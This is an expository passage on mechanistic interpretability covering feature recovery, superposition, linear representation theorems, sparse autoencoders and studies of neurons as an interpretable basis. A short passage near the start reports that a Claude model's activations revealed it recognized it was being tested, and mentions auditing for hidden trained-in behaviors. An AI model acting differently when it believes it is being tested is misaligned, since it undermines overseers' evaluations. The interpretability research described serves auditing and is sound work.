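# Recovering interpretable active features from neural network activations

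## The recovery problem and its four steps

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer computes a list of numbers for that input, called an activation. The activation encodes properties of the input that a person could recognize, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a dog's nose. Researchers call these properties features, and the features present in an activation are its active features. Recovering them means working out which features are present and how strong each one is.

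The task belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, but its mathematics is older. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the mathematics to 1990s research on vision and signal processing, which described an image or other signal as the sum of a few parts drawn from a large set.

Recovered features are mainly used for auditing, because activations can contain information that the model's output leaves out. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers testing Anthropic's Claude models for misbehavior found the words "fake" and "fictional" in the activations, a sign that the model had recognized that it was being tested. Auditors also look for hidden behaviors that further training has put into a model, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron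 Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that reading individual neurons helped with this.

### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

Most current work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of M numbers (several thousand in a large model). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds to it twice. An attention block adds information gathered from other tokens, then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, also called a feed-forward block, adds the result of a calculation on that token alone. The residual stream after any layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. In early layers, it encodes little more than the token's identity.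 After the last layer, the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix to produce scores for the next token. Most studies try to decompose this kind of activation, the M numbers at one token after one layer.

An MLP block computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the incoming residual stream vector, the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ are learned in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of σ(W₁h + b₁) is the value of one neuron. A block usually has several times more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. As Shone and Dunlap point out, each neuron adds to the stream its value times one fixed vector, its own column of W₂. The list of all the neuron values in a block is also an activation, and one can look for features in it just as in the residual stream. In vision networks, the word "neuron" covers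 any unit or channel.

The entries of the residual stream do not count as neurons. The function σ acts on neurons one at a time, which makes each neuron's axis special, but nothing comparable happens to the entries of the stream. One could rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, which would change the entries without changing what the network computes.

### What it means for a feature to be active

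A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) gives the example of a vision model processing a picture of a dog. The activation in some layer might combine a "dog fur at this part of the picture" feature with features for a patch of grassy texture, part of a dog's nose, and perhaps other things that people would find harder to understand. These features are active, meaning that their strengths in this activation are above zero. The thousands of other features the model may have, such as those for car wheels or handwriting, are inactive.

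Papers differ on what it means for a network to represent a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions of a feature and wrote with one in mind, roughly a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron, but they advised against committing to any definition early. Barez and colleagues count a structure in the activations as a feature for a concept only if it predicts the concept's presence and also has a causal bearing on it, so that strengthening or suppressing the structure changes what the model does. A direction in the activations can predict a concept without having this causal role, in which case it is not a feature under their definition.

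### The problem in symbols

Write a for the activation, a vector in M dimensions. Suppose the network has N features, and feature i has a direction dᵢ, a vector of length one in the same M dimensions. The recovery problem is to write

a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + e,

with one term for each of the N features, where zᵢ ≥ 0 is the strength of feature i, only a few of the zᵢ are above zero, and the remainder e is small. The list of strengths z is the code of the activation. A feature is active exactly when its entry in the code is non-zero. (Fixing the length of dᵢ at one is a convention, needed because doubling dᵢ and halving zᵢ would otherwise give the same sum.)

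Researchers can record as many activations as they like by running text through the model, but as Hänni and colleagues stress, both the directions and the strengths are unknown. Even if the directions were known, they might not determine the strengths. If there are at most M directions and they are linearly independent, linear algebra gives the strengths. If there are more than M, an activation generally has infinitely many decompositions, because almost any M of the directions can be combined to produce any vector. Selecting the right decomposition requires a further assumption about networks and their data, and the usual choice is sparsity. A network may have a great many features, but any single input should involve only a few, so most of the strengths should be zero.

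### The four steps

Getting from an activation to a list of active features takes four steps. Papers often don't distinguish between them, which makes it hard to tell where a method has gone wrong.

1. The representation map is the rule that relates an activation to the features it represents. The sum above is one such rule, the linear one. Theory tends to state it from features to activation, as Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, do: features give rise to an input, the network turns the input into an activation, and the map is the two stages taken together.
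2. The basis is the set of units or directions in which one chooses to describe the activation. It might be the model's own neurons, a dictionary of directions learned from data (each direction in it is an atom), or one direction for every word in the model's vocabulary. The term is looser here than in linear algebra, since such a set may hold more directions than there are dimensions.
3. Encoding scores the activation against each member of the basis, most simply by an inner product.
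4. Decomposition decides which few features account for the activation, how much each contributes, and what is left over.

Encoding and decomposition are the pair that people most easily confuse, because both end in a number for each feature. Suppose one scores the activation against d₁. The inner product comes to

d₁·a = z₁ + z₂(d₁·d₂) + z₃(d₁·d₃) + … + d₁·e.

The first term is the strength we want. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the terms after it cross-talk, because every other active feature whose direction overlaps with d₁ contributes to the score. If all the directions were at right angles, there would be no cross-talk, and scores would equal strengths apart from the remainder. For example, two directions, perhaps for "dog" and "puppy", might have an inner product of 0.8. If an activation consists of the "dog" direction alone at strength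 1, encoding gives scores of 1 and 0.8, as if both features were active, while decomposition gives strengths of 1 and 0, with no remainder.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream, which gives more directions than the stream has dimensions. Ranking the tokens by the inner product of their directions with an activation gives one list of concepts. Searching for a small set of directions, usually 25 at most, whose weighted sum comes closest to the activation gives a different list, typically with less repetition. Unlike the ranking, the search also shows what part of the activation the chosen directions leave out. In that study, the chosen directions never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance of the activations, so most of each activation could not be described by a small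 set of token directions.

The most common tool in the field, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), does encoding and decomposition in one pass. It is a small network, trained on recorded activations, that computes the code z = ReLU(Wa + b) from an activation a. Multiplying by W scores the activation against each atom, and adding b and applying ReLU sets the low scores to zero. A second matrix D, whose columns are the atoms, turns the code back into an approximate activation Dz, leaving the remainder a − Dz. Training adjusts W, b and D together to make the remainder small and the code sparse, so the SAE also learns its own basis. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applied an SAE to the model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the result as an activation explained by a small set of active features out of a large pool.

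Classical sparse coding instead searches, separately for each activation, for the code z that minimizes ‖a − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. This is the squared size of the remainder plus a penalty on the total strength in the code, with λ setting the balance between them. Klindt and colleagues describe the SAE as an amortized version of this search, in which one learned function replaces the optimization that would otherwise run again for every activation. This saves an enormous amount of computation when there are billions of activations, but a single layer of scores and cut-offs cannot compare alternative explanations of an activation the way a search can. Papers on SAEs commonly call the atoms themselves "features", but a given atom may not correspond to a property that the network represents, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from treating the two as the same by definition.

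### Superposition

Recovering features would not be very difficult if each had its own dimension. Superposition is the idea that a network instead stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. At most M directions in M dimensions can all be perpendicular to each other, so with more than M features, some must overlap. Shi and colleagues also require that some single decoder be able to read each feature's value back to within a stated tolerance. Without this condition, any set of overlapping directions would qualify, including sets from which nobody could recover anything.

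A polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things, can occur without superposition. For example, if two neurons represent two features along perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features. Because the directions are still perpendicular, rotating them back restores one neuron per feature with no loss of information.

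Superposition lets two features share a dimension, and both remain readable when the features are sparse and the decoder is nonlinear. In the smallest case, which Shi and colleagues work through, two features point in opposite directions along one dimension. Each is independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0), and the activation is the first value minus the second. A decoder reads a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. It fails only when both are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability p². For p = 0.05, that is one input in 400, and the decoder accounts for about 95 percent of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for 50 percent, however rare the features are.

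Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that such arrangements can arise from training alone. Their toy networks received artificial feature values, each zero with some fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The networks were trained to compress these values into a layer with fewer dimensions than features, then reconstruct them with a ReLU at the output. One network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, it represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, but when they were sparse, it kept more of them, in overlapping directions. When the five were equally important and each was non-zero 5 percent of the time, their directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features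 were.

The study did much to turn the field towards learned dictionaries, but it came with the caveats that its networks were tiny, its data were synthetic, and it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and researchers including Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now dispute that it was ever the right explanation for the early evidence.

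### Three features in a plane

A small example makes the steps concrete. Let the activation have two dimensions and let there be three features, with directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

These are three arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other, and the inner product of any two is −1/2. Elhage and colleagues note that this triangle is the best arrangement in a plane for three equally important and equally sparse features.

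If we treat the two coordinate axes as neurons, the horizontal axis responds to all three features, positively to the first and negatively to the others. The vertical axis does not respond to the first feature and responds to the other two with opposite signs. No other pair of axes would give each feature its own axis. An axis does not respond to a feature only when the feature's direction is perpendicular to it, and in a plane the directions perpendicular to a given axis all lie on a single line. No two of d₁, d₂ and d₃ lie on one line, so any axis must respond to at least two of the three features. Every "neuron" in this plane is therefore polysemantic.

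A basis of three directions fits the features, but the code is no longer unique. The three arrows add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount doesn't change the activation. The activation (1, 0) could come from the first feature alone at strength 1, or from all three at strengths 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. All three features at equal strength give the same activation as no features, so no method can tell those two inputs apart. As long as at most two features are active and no strength is negative, the sparsest code is the correct one, although the inner-product scores can differ a good deal from the strengths in that code.

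## When the map between features and activations is linear

Writing an activation as the sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … assumes that features combine by addition. This isn't guaranteed, because a deep network applies one nonlinear function after another, and its activation for two objects together could have little relation to its activations for each object alone. A few direct tests and some theorems about what training produces support the assumption, but both have gaps.

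### Additivity and the linear representation hypothesis

Klindt and colleagues take their definition of additivity from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who stated it in 1990. Let Ψ(p) be the activation that represents a proposition p, such as "there is an elephant". The representation is additive if, for any two propositions,

Ψ(p₁ and p₂) = Ψ(p₁) + Ψ(p₂).

Smolensky called this superposition, but the definition does not require overlapping directions, as the current sense of the word does.

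A linear map is both additive and homogeneous. Homogeneity means that doubling the strength of a feature doubles its contribution. Klindt and colleagues note that a continuous additive map is automatically homogeneous. We can write a linear map as a matrix with one column per feature, and these columns are the feature directions.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that trained networks work this way. In the version that Shi and colleagues give, one starts with a list of properties of the input. The hypothesis holds for that list if each property has a direction such that, for inputs from a given distribution, the activation is approximately the sum of the directions, each multiplied by the value of its property. This is less strict than Smolensky's definition, since the sum only has to be roughly right on the kind of input the network normally receives. The hypothesis may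 also hold for one list of properties and fail for another. (A plain sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" cannot show which color goes with which shape, for instance.)

### Adding an elephant to a pink ball

Klindt and colleagues tested additivity directly. They generated three images with GPT-4, one of an elephant, one of a pink ball, and one of both together. They passed each image through ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, added the activations for the first two, and measured the cosine similarity between this sum and the activation for the third. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length one, so it equals 1 when they point the same way. They repeated the test with photographs of a dog, a cat, and the two animals together.

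The baseline was the similarity between the activations of the two separate images. Over ten examples, the sum of the activations beat the baseline with p < 10⁻⁵. Adding the raw pixels instead gave no significant difference (p ≈ 0.88). This makes sense, because adding the pixels of two pictures produces a blurry double exposure rather than a picture of both objects, so any additivity must come from the network.

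Subtraction also worked, at least in the one example shown. The activation for a pink ball, minus the one for a ball, plus the one for an elephant, was roughly the activation for a pink elephant. So "pink" seems to have much the same direction in both contexts.

This result is suggestive, but it comes from a small test of one network on objects that are easy to tell apart. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it cannot distinguish the sum of two activations from their average, and it doesn't test homogeneity. The baseline is also rather lenient, because the sum of two activations could be closer to a third than the two are to each other even without additivity. The activations for any two images probably share a component, and adding them strengthens it relative to what is specific to each image. Pixels also share components across images, so the null result for pixels suggests that this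 isn't the whole explanation.

### Why training might produce a linear map

In the theoretical argument for linearity, the representation map has two stages. Latent variables z, such as the size of an object or the brightness of the light, produce an image x = g(z), and the network turns the image into an activation a = f(x). Both functions are highly nonlinear, but Klindt and colleagues argue that training makes their composition f∘g (g followed by f) linear, because the network learns to undo the nonlinearity of g. They concede that it is controversial to assume a definite set of latent variables generated the data, but they think the argument also works with features extracted from the data.

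The argument depends on a theorem that Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved for networks that sort inputs into classes. It assumes the following:

- The latent variables of an input form a point z on a sphere of radius one in M dimensions.
- There is a finite set of classes, and each class c has a center v_c on the sphere. The centers are numerous and spread out enough for the differences between them to span all M dimensions.
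- Points in a class cluster around its center with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where κ sets how tight the cluster is. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the sphere's equivalent of a bell curve.
- The function g is continuous and never produces the same input from two different points.
- The network has a continuous encoder f with M outputs, followed by a linear classifier that gives class c the score w_c·f(x). Together they reach the global minimum of the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification.

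Under these assumptions, f∘g is linear. A short calculation shows why. At the global minimum, the network's class probabilities equal the true ones. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the true probability of class c proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), while the network's probability is proportional to exp(w_c·f(g(z))). Dividing the probability of class c by that of another class b and taking logarithms gives

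(w_c − w_b)·f(g(z)) = κ(v_c − v_b)·z.

The left side is linear in the activation and the right side is linear in the latent variables. Each pair of classes gives one such equation. Since the centers are spread out, there are enough equations to solve for f(g(z)), and the solution is a fixed matrix times z.

The linearity in this calculation comes from the assumed shape of the clusters, whose log-density is linear in z. With clusters of another shape, the activation would be linear in some other function of z. Reizinger and colleagues found results consistent with this when they trained classifiers on synthetic data and measured how much of the variance of the true latent variables a linear map could recover from the activations. With 5 latent variables and 100 classes, the map recovered 99.8 percent for the assumed clusters and 99.6 percent for normally distributed clusters, whose log-density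 ratios are also linear, but only 85.4 percent for Laplace-distributed clusters, whose ratios are not.

### What "up to a linear transformation" leaves open

The theorem states that networks recover the latent variables "up to a linear transformation". This means that a = Lz for some invertible matrix L, which the theorem does not determine.

Suppose there are two latent variables, the size and the brightness of an object. The two entries of the activation might be size and brightness. They might also be size plus brightness and size minus brightness, or any other pair of independent mixtures, and the map would be linear in every case. More generally, for any invertible matrix R,

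a = Lz = (LR⁻¹)(Rz),

so the mixed variables Rz fit the activations exactly as well as the original variables z do. Reizinger and colleagues also proved a stricter version for a related task, in which every training example gets its own label and the classifier's weight vectors have length one. There the transformation can only be a rotation or reflection, together with an overall change of scale, but the rotation is still arbitrary.

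Linearity therefore implies that the latent variables lie along directions in activation space, but it doesn't determine which ones. Researchers need another criterion, such as sparsity or the positions of the neurons, to choose a basis.

### How well the premises hold

The most serious problem is that the theorem assumes the activation has as many dimensions as there are latent variables, but under superposition it has fewer. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch in their argument, which uses the theorem to establish linearity and then sparse coding to undo superposition.

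When the number of latent variables, N, is larger than the number of values in the activation, M, the right side of the equation for pairs of classes can vary in N independent ways, but the left side depends on only M numbers. No network of that width can match the true probabilities, so the equation never holds exactly and the derivation does not apply. The map might still be roughly linear for the best network available, but showing that would need a different proof. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues can't settle the question, because their compression step was linear by construction.

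The theorem's assumption of a sphere is also awkward, because a typical point on a sphere has hardly any coordinates equal to zero, whereas sparse features are zero most of the time. The sum of two points on a sphere is also generally not on the sphere. If "elephant" and "pink ball" were two such points, the theorem would not apply to their sum, which is the case that additivity is about. Some real variables, such as the pose of an object, fit neither a sphere nor a flat space.

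Finally, real training uses limited data and may not reach the global minimum. In simulations with 100 classes and 1,000 samples, the recovered variance fell from 99.8 percent with 5 latent variables to 97.2 percent with 10 and 82.1 percent with 20, even though the data met every assumption. With 5 variables but much tighter clusters, only 65.5 percent was recovered. Reizinger and colleagues say that methods of this kind commonly have difficulty with higher dimensions, but 20 is far below the thousands of dimensions in a language model. The theorem shows how linear representations could arise in an idealized problem, which makes them less surprising, but it does not establish that a network in superposition has them.

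### Results for next-token prediction

Next-token prediction is also a classification task. The classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, each with its own weight vector, and the loss is again cross-entropy. Similar reasoning should therefore apply to language models, and two groups have worked it out in different ways.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) compares models with each other, without assuming latent variables. If two models assign the same probabilities to every next token, the parts of their final activations that have no effect on these probabilities can still differ arbitrarily. The paper proves that the remaining part in one model is an invertible linear transformation of that part in the other, even when the models have different numbers of dimensions. Under some further conditions, it follows that certain linear properties each hold in all models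 with the same predictions or in none of them. For example, if a linear function of a text's activation predicts one model's answer when asked whether the text is in English, the same is true of the others.

This could explain why linear structure appears in so many models once it appears in one, but not why it appears in the first place. The premise of identical predictions is also an idealization. Marconato and colleagues point out that models of this type give every possible text a probability above zero, including texts that never occur, so they cannot match the true distribution exactly.

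Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, did connect activations to latent variables. They supposed that discrete concepts, such as the topic of a text, generate both the context x and the next token. If c₁, c₂, … are all the possible combinations of concept values, then the final activation is approximately

a ≈ A·(log P(c₁|x), log P(c₂|x), …) + b,

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. Because A need not be square, there can be far more combinations than dimensions, which removes the main obstacle in the theorem for classifiers. The text also doesn't have to reveal every concept with certainty.

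Even if this theorem holds for a model, it does not imply that the model's activations are sparse sums of concepts. In a sparse code, anything absent has a strength of zero, but the quantities in the theorem's sum are logarithms of probabilities, which are large negative numbers for combinations that the context rules out.

The conditions are also demanding. The approximation becomes exact only as the context and the next token come close to determining all the concepts. The proof further requires a set with one more token than there are dimensions. The vectors of these tokens must vary enough to span the space, but the tokens must all imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts. Liu and colleagues find this plausible because a token usually depends on only a few concepts. But a word like "goalkeeper" must substantially change the probability that a text is about sports, and a large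 model would need thousands of tokens that don't cause such changes.

They tested a consequence of the theorem on models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families, using 27 pairs of inputs that each differ in one binary concept. For each pair, they compared the difference between the two activations with the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell them apart. The two vectors aligned when they belonged to the same concept, but mostly did not when they belonged to different ones. Alignment within a concept is weak evidence, since a classifier trained to separate two points will tend to point from one to the other. The lack of alignment between concepts is more informative, because it means the 27 concepts have largely separate directions.

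All three theorems concern the activation just before the output. Attempts to recover features mostly use activations from middle layers, which pass through further nonlinear layers before the loss. The closest substitute there is to use the model's later layers to estimate how an activation will affect the output.

### A linear sum and a linear readout

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis, which is often treated as a single claim, into two. Linear representation is the claim that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility is the claim that a linear probe can read off each feature. The probe for feature i is a fixed vector bᵢ whose inner product with the activation must be within some tolerance ε of the feature's strength zᵢ on every allowed input.

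Neither property implies the other. In the earlier example of two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension, the activation is a linear sum, but no linear probe reads either feature well. Conversely, if an activation has the three entries z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂, linear probes can read both features exactly, but the activation is not a linear sum of them because the third entry is their product.

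Evidence for one claim therefore may not support the other. For instance, Reizinger and colleagues trained linear decoders on the activations of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, to predict properties that people had noted in the images. In most cases the decoders did significantly better than chance. This result supports linear accessibility, but testing additivity requires tests like the one with the elephant and the ball.

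A feature's probe can also point in a different direction from the feature. Suppose the overlapping "dog" and "puppy" directions from the earlier example are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A probe along the "dog" direction picks up cross-talk from "puppy". The probe (1, −4/3), which points about 53 degrees away from the "dog" direction, gives 1 for "dog" and 0 for "puppy", since 0.8 − (4/3)(0.6) = 0. To keep cross-talk low, each probe needs to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions.

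Garg and colleagues show that every probe can work even when all the feature directions are almost parallel to each other and each is almost perpendicular to its own probe. Such arrangements need long vectors. If all directions and probes have length one, each probe must nearly coincide with its feature's direction as the tolerance shrinks. The distinction between probe and direction is relevant to SAEs, where researchers have often wondered whether a feature's true direction is the vector that scores the activation or the one that rebuilds it. The two vectors serve different purposes, and there is no reason they should be equal.

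### How many features fit in a layer

The two claims lead to different answers about how much a layer can hold. Suppose there are N features, at most k of which are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. If the activation only has to be a linear sum, and any decoder may read it, then a number of dimensions

M of order k log(N/k)

is enough to recover every strength exactly, by a classical result on sparse signals. If linear probes must also be able to read every feature to within ε, Garg and colleagues prove that

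M of order (k²/ε²) log N is enough, and M of order (k²/log k) log(N/k) is necessary.

In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The cases differ in how many dimensions they require as the number of active features, k, increases. With linear probes, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as k².

To prove that the larger width is enough, they choose the directions at random, with every entry equal to 1/√M or −1/√M, and use each direction as its own probe. If no two directions have an inner product of more than ε/k in size, then the cross-talk from k active features cannot exceed ε. Random directions satisfy this with probability at least 1 − δ when

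M = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln N + ln(1/δ)).

With a million features, 10 of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 25,800 dimensions. This tolerance is just enough to tell a feature of strength 1 from an absent one. Increasing the total to a billion features raises the number of dimensions to only about 36,800, while increasing the active features to 20, still out of a million, raises it to about 103,000. With an unrestricted decoder, k ln(N/k) is about 115 for 10 active features and 216 for 20, before multiplying by a constant that the classical result does not specify.

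The proof that linear probes need this many dimensions uses the matrix of inner products between all N probes and all N feature directions. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, and its rank is at most M. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a low-rank matrix with such a diagonal cannot be close to zero everywhere else. The same applies to any large enough subset of the features, so every such subset contains two features that interfere. A counting argument then shows that some feature interferes with at least 2k others. At least k of these push its score in the same direction, so if those k are active together, the error exceeds ε.

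The limit still holds when each probe has a bias and a ReLU, as in the encoder of a standard SAE. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are either present or absent, with any increasing function applied to the linear score.

These guarantees are for the worst case, and Shi and colleagues caution that average accuracy can behave differently. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, the formula above covers only 3 active features. If 100 features are active at strength 1 and the feature directions are random, the cross-talk terms on a typical input have mixed signs and mostly cancel, leaving an error of about √(100/4,096), or 0.16, in each score. Nearly all the active features would then score above 0.5. But so would about 700 inactive ones, because there are a million features in total, and a cut-off at 0.5 would return about seven false features for every true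 one.

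## Neurons as the basis

A linear map determines the feature directions only up to an unknown mixture, so researchers need some other reason to prefer one basis. For the model's own neurons, that reason is how the network computes.

### Why neurons are a natural choice

An MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons changes what the network computes. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees to get (√2, 0), then apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1).

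Unrelated features can also interfere when they share a neuron. Suppose one feature raises a neuron's input by 1 and another lowers it by 1. When both are present, they cancel and ReLU outputs zero, so later layers can't detect either feature from this neuron. Researchers call the neuron axes a privileged basis because the architecture encourages features to align with them. The architecture doesn't force this alignment, so it has to be tested empirically.

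Most recent language models use gated neurons, usually of a type called SwiGLU, which have two input vectors instead of one. Let h be the incoming residual stream vector (after a rescaling step). A neuron with gate vector g and second input vector u has the value

z = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h), where SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The neuron then adds zw to the residual stream, where w is its fixed output vector. SiLU(x) is close to x for large positive x and close to zero for large negative x, so the gate score g·h works like a switch. If g·h = 4 and u·h = −2, the neuron's value z is about −7.9. If g·h = −4, z is only about 0.14. A gated neuron can add a large amount of either w or −w, and studies often treat its positive and negative values, called its poles, as separate units. Researchers add steering vectors to the stream to change a model's behavior, and Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated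 steering vector".

We can test the effect of a neuron's output vector by adding it directly to the residual stream. The *Neuron Persona Library* did this for all 442,368 neurons of the model Qwen3-8B, asking the model "Who are you?" once with each vector added and once with its opposite. In about 4 percent of the 884,736 replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. For one neuron in layer 7, it answered "I am a smallpox virus." The added vectors were very large, up to 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream vector, so the replies are weak evidence of what the neurons do at ordinary strengths.

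Neurons also avoid the ambiguity that makes decomposition hard. Each of Qwen3-8B's MLP blocks has 12,288 neurons, but the residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors must be linearly dependent. This means we can't work out how much each neuron contributed from the block's output alone. But the model computes every neuron's value before producing that output, so we can record the values directly. They reconstruct the output exactly, though they aren't guaranteed to be sparse or interpretable.

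### How neurons fell out of favor

Early studies of neural networks found many neurons that corresponded to recognizable concepts. The best-known exception was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a possible explanation for why unrelated things share a neuron. A car feature in InceptionV1 appeared to spread across a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They concluded that the network was storing the car as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. This became the standard example of superposition in a real network. If this explanation was right, features shared a neuron because they didn't interfere much with each other, and researchers could learn almost nothing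 from the grouping. They would have to separate the features before they could study them.

Two studies in 2023 extended this pessimism to language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. One neuron was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started used one language model to explain the neurons of another, and found only about 1.7 percent of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

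The alternative was to learn a new set of units from the activations. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components* presented these learned features as largely universal between models and useful for steering them. The architecture fixes the number of neurons, but researchers can choose the number of learned features, which the paper described as a "knob" for setting how finely one sees the model.

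Low scores for explanations can reflect poor explanations as well as messy neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to describe neurons and used it on every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On automated metrics, its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. This made descriptions easy to produce, but a description as good as an expert's can still be poor if experts can't explain the neuron either.

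### Small circuits made of neurons

The case for neurons recovered partly because earlier comparisons were flawed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers comparing SAEs with the model's own units had often taken those units from the MLP block's output. The entries of that output, like those of the residual stream, are not neurons, so a fair comparison would use the neuron values inside the block.

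They made this comparison on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and given "The parent", the reverse. They measured this preference as m, the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs, and looked for a small set of units, called a circuit, that was responsible for it. To find one, they estimated each unit's effect on m and took the units with the largest effects. They then set all the other units of that type to their average values and computed

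faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with no circuit) / (m for the full model − m with no circuit).

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the model's preference. The researchers also set the circuit's own units to their averages to check that the preference disappeared.

Circuits made of neuron values were about 100 times smaller than those made of MLP outputs. SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller, but the rest of the gap came from the method for estimating effects. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages a gradient over several points between two inputs, and its estimates are noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which takes a single gradient after replacing the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, similar to the SAEs. The neuron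 circuits also had no error term, whereas the SAE circuits could include the SAE's own error as a unit that nobody can interpret.

This is a strong result for one narrow behavior. The study compares sentences that differ in grammatical number, so the comparison excludes anything the model represents equally in both. Setting the other neurons to their average values also preserves their typical contribution, so the model may use more than the circuit's 200 neurons to process a sentence. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question that requires it to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state, and could change the answer by changing those neurons.

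### Rereading the old examples

The individual neurons in a small circuit may not be understandable. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that most neurons are understandable and that the classic evidence for superposition was a mistake.

If the dog neurons were storing the car, some later neuron would have to read that particular combination. Cammarata found no neuron that does, and now thinks the connections were ordinary generalization. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure to replace this one. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that he now believes the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts.

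Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. With the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for specific kinds, rather than becoming more mixed, as they should have if superposition were responsible for the mixed neurons.

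This is good evidence that InceptionV1's last layer was messy for reasons specific to InceptionV1. It also weakens the general case for superposition among neurons, which relied heavily on that model. But evidence from a vision model doesn't show what happens in language models, and "easy to interpret" was Cammarata's own judgment.

Cammarata gives preliminary figures for one language model, Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90 percent of its neuron poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains related uses during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the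 neuron after training might think it combined unrelated things.

### Predicting neurons from descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a companion study that Cammarata co-wrote, tested the claim more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

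They first tested how many neurons the model needs. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 percent. This suggests that weak activations, which are often the hardest to explain, mostly have little effect on the model's predictions. However, loss is an average over tokens, so a small rise could hide a large effect on a few of them.

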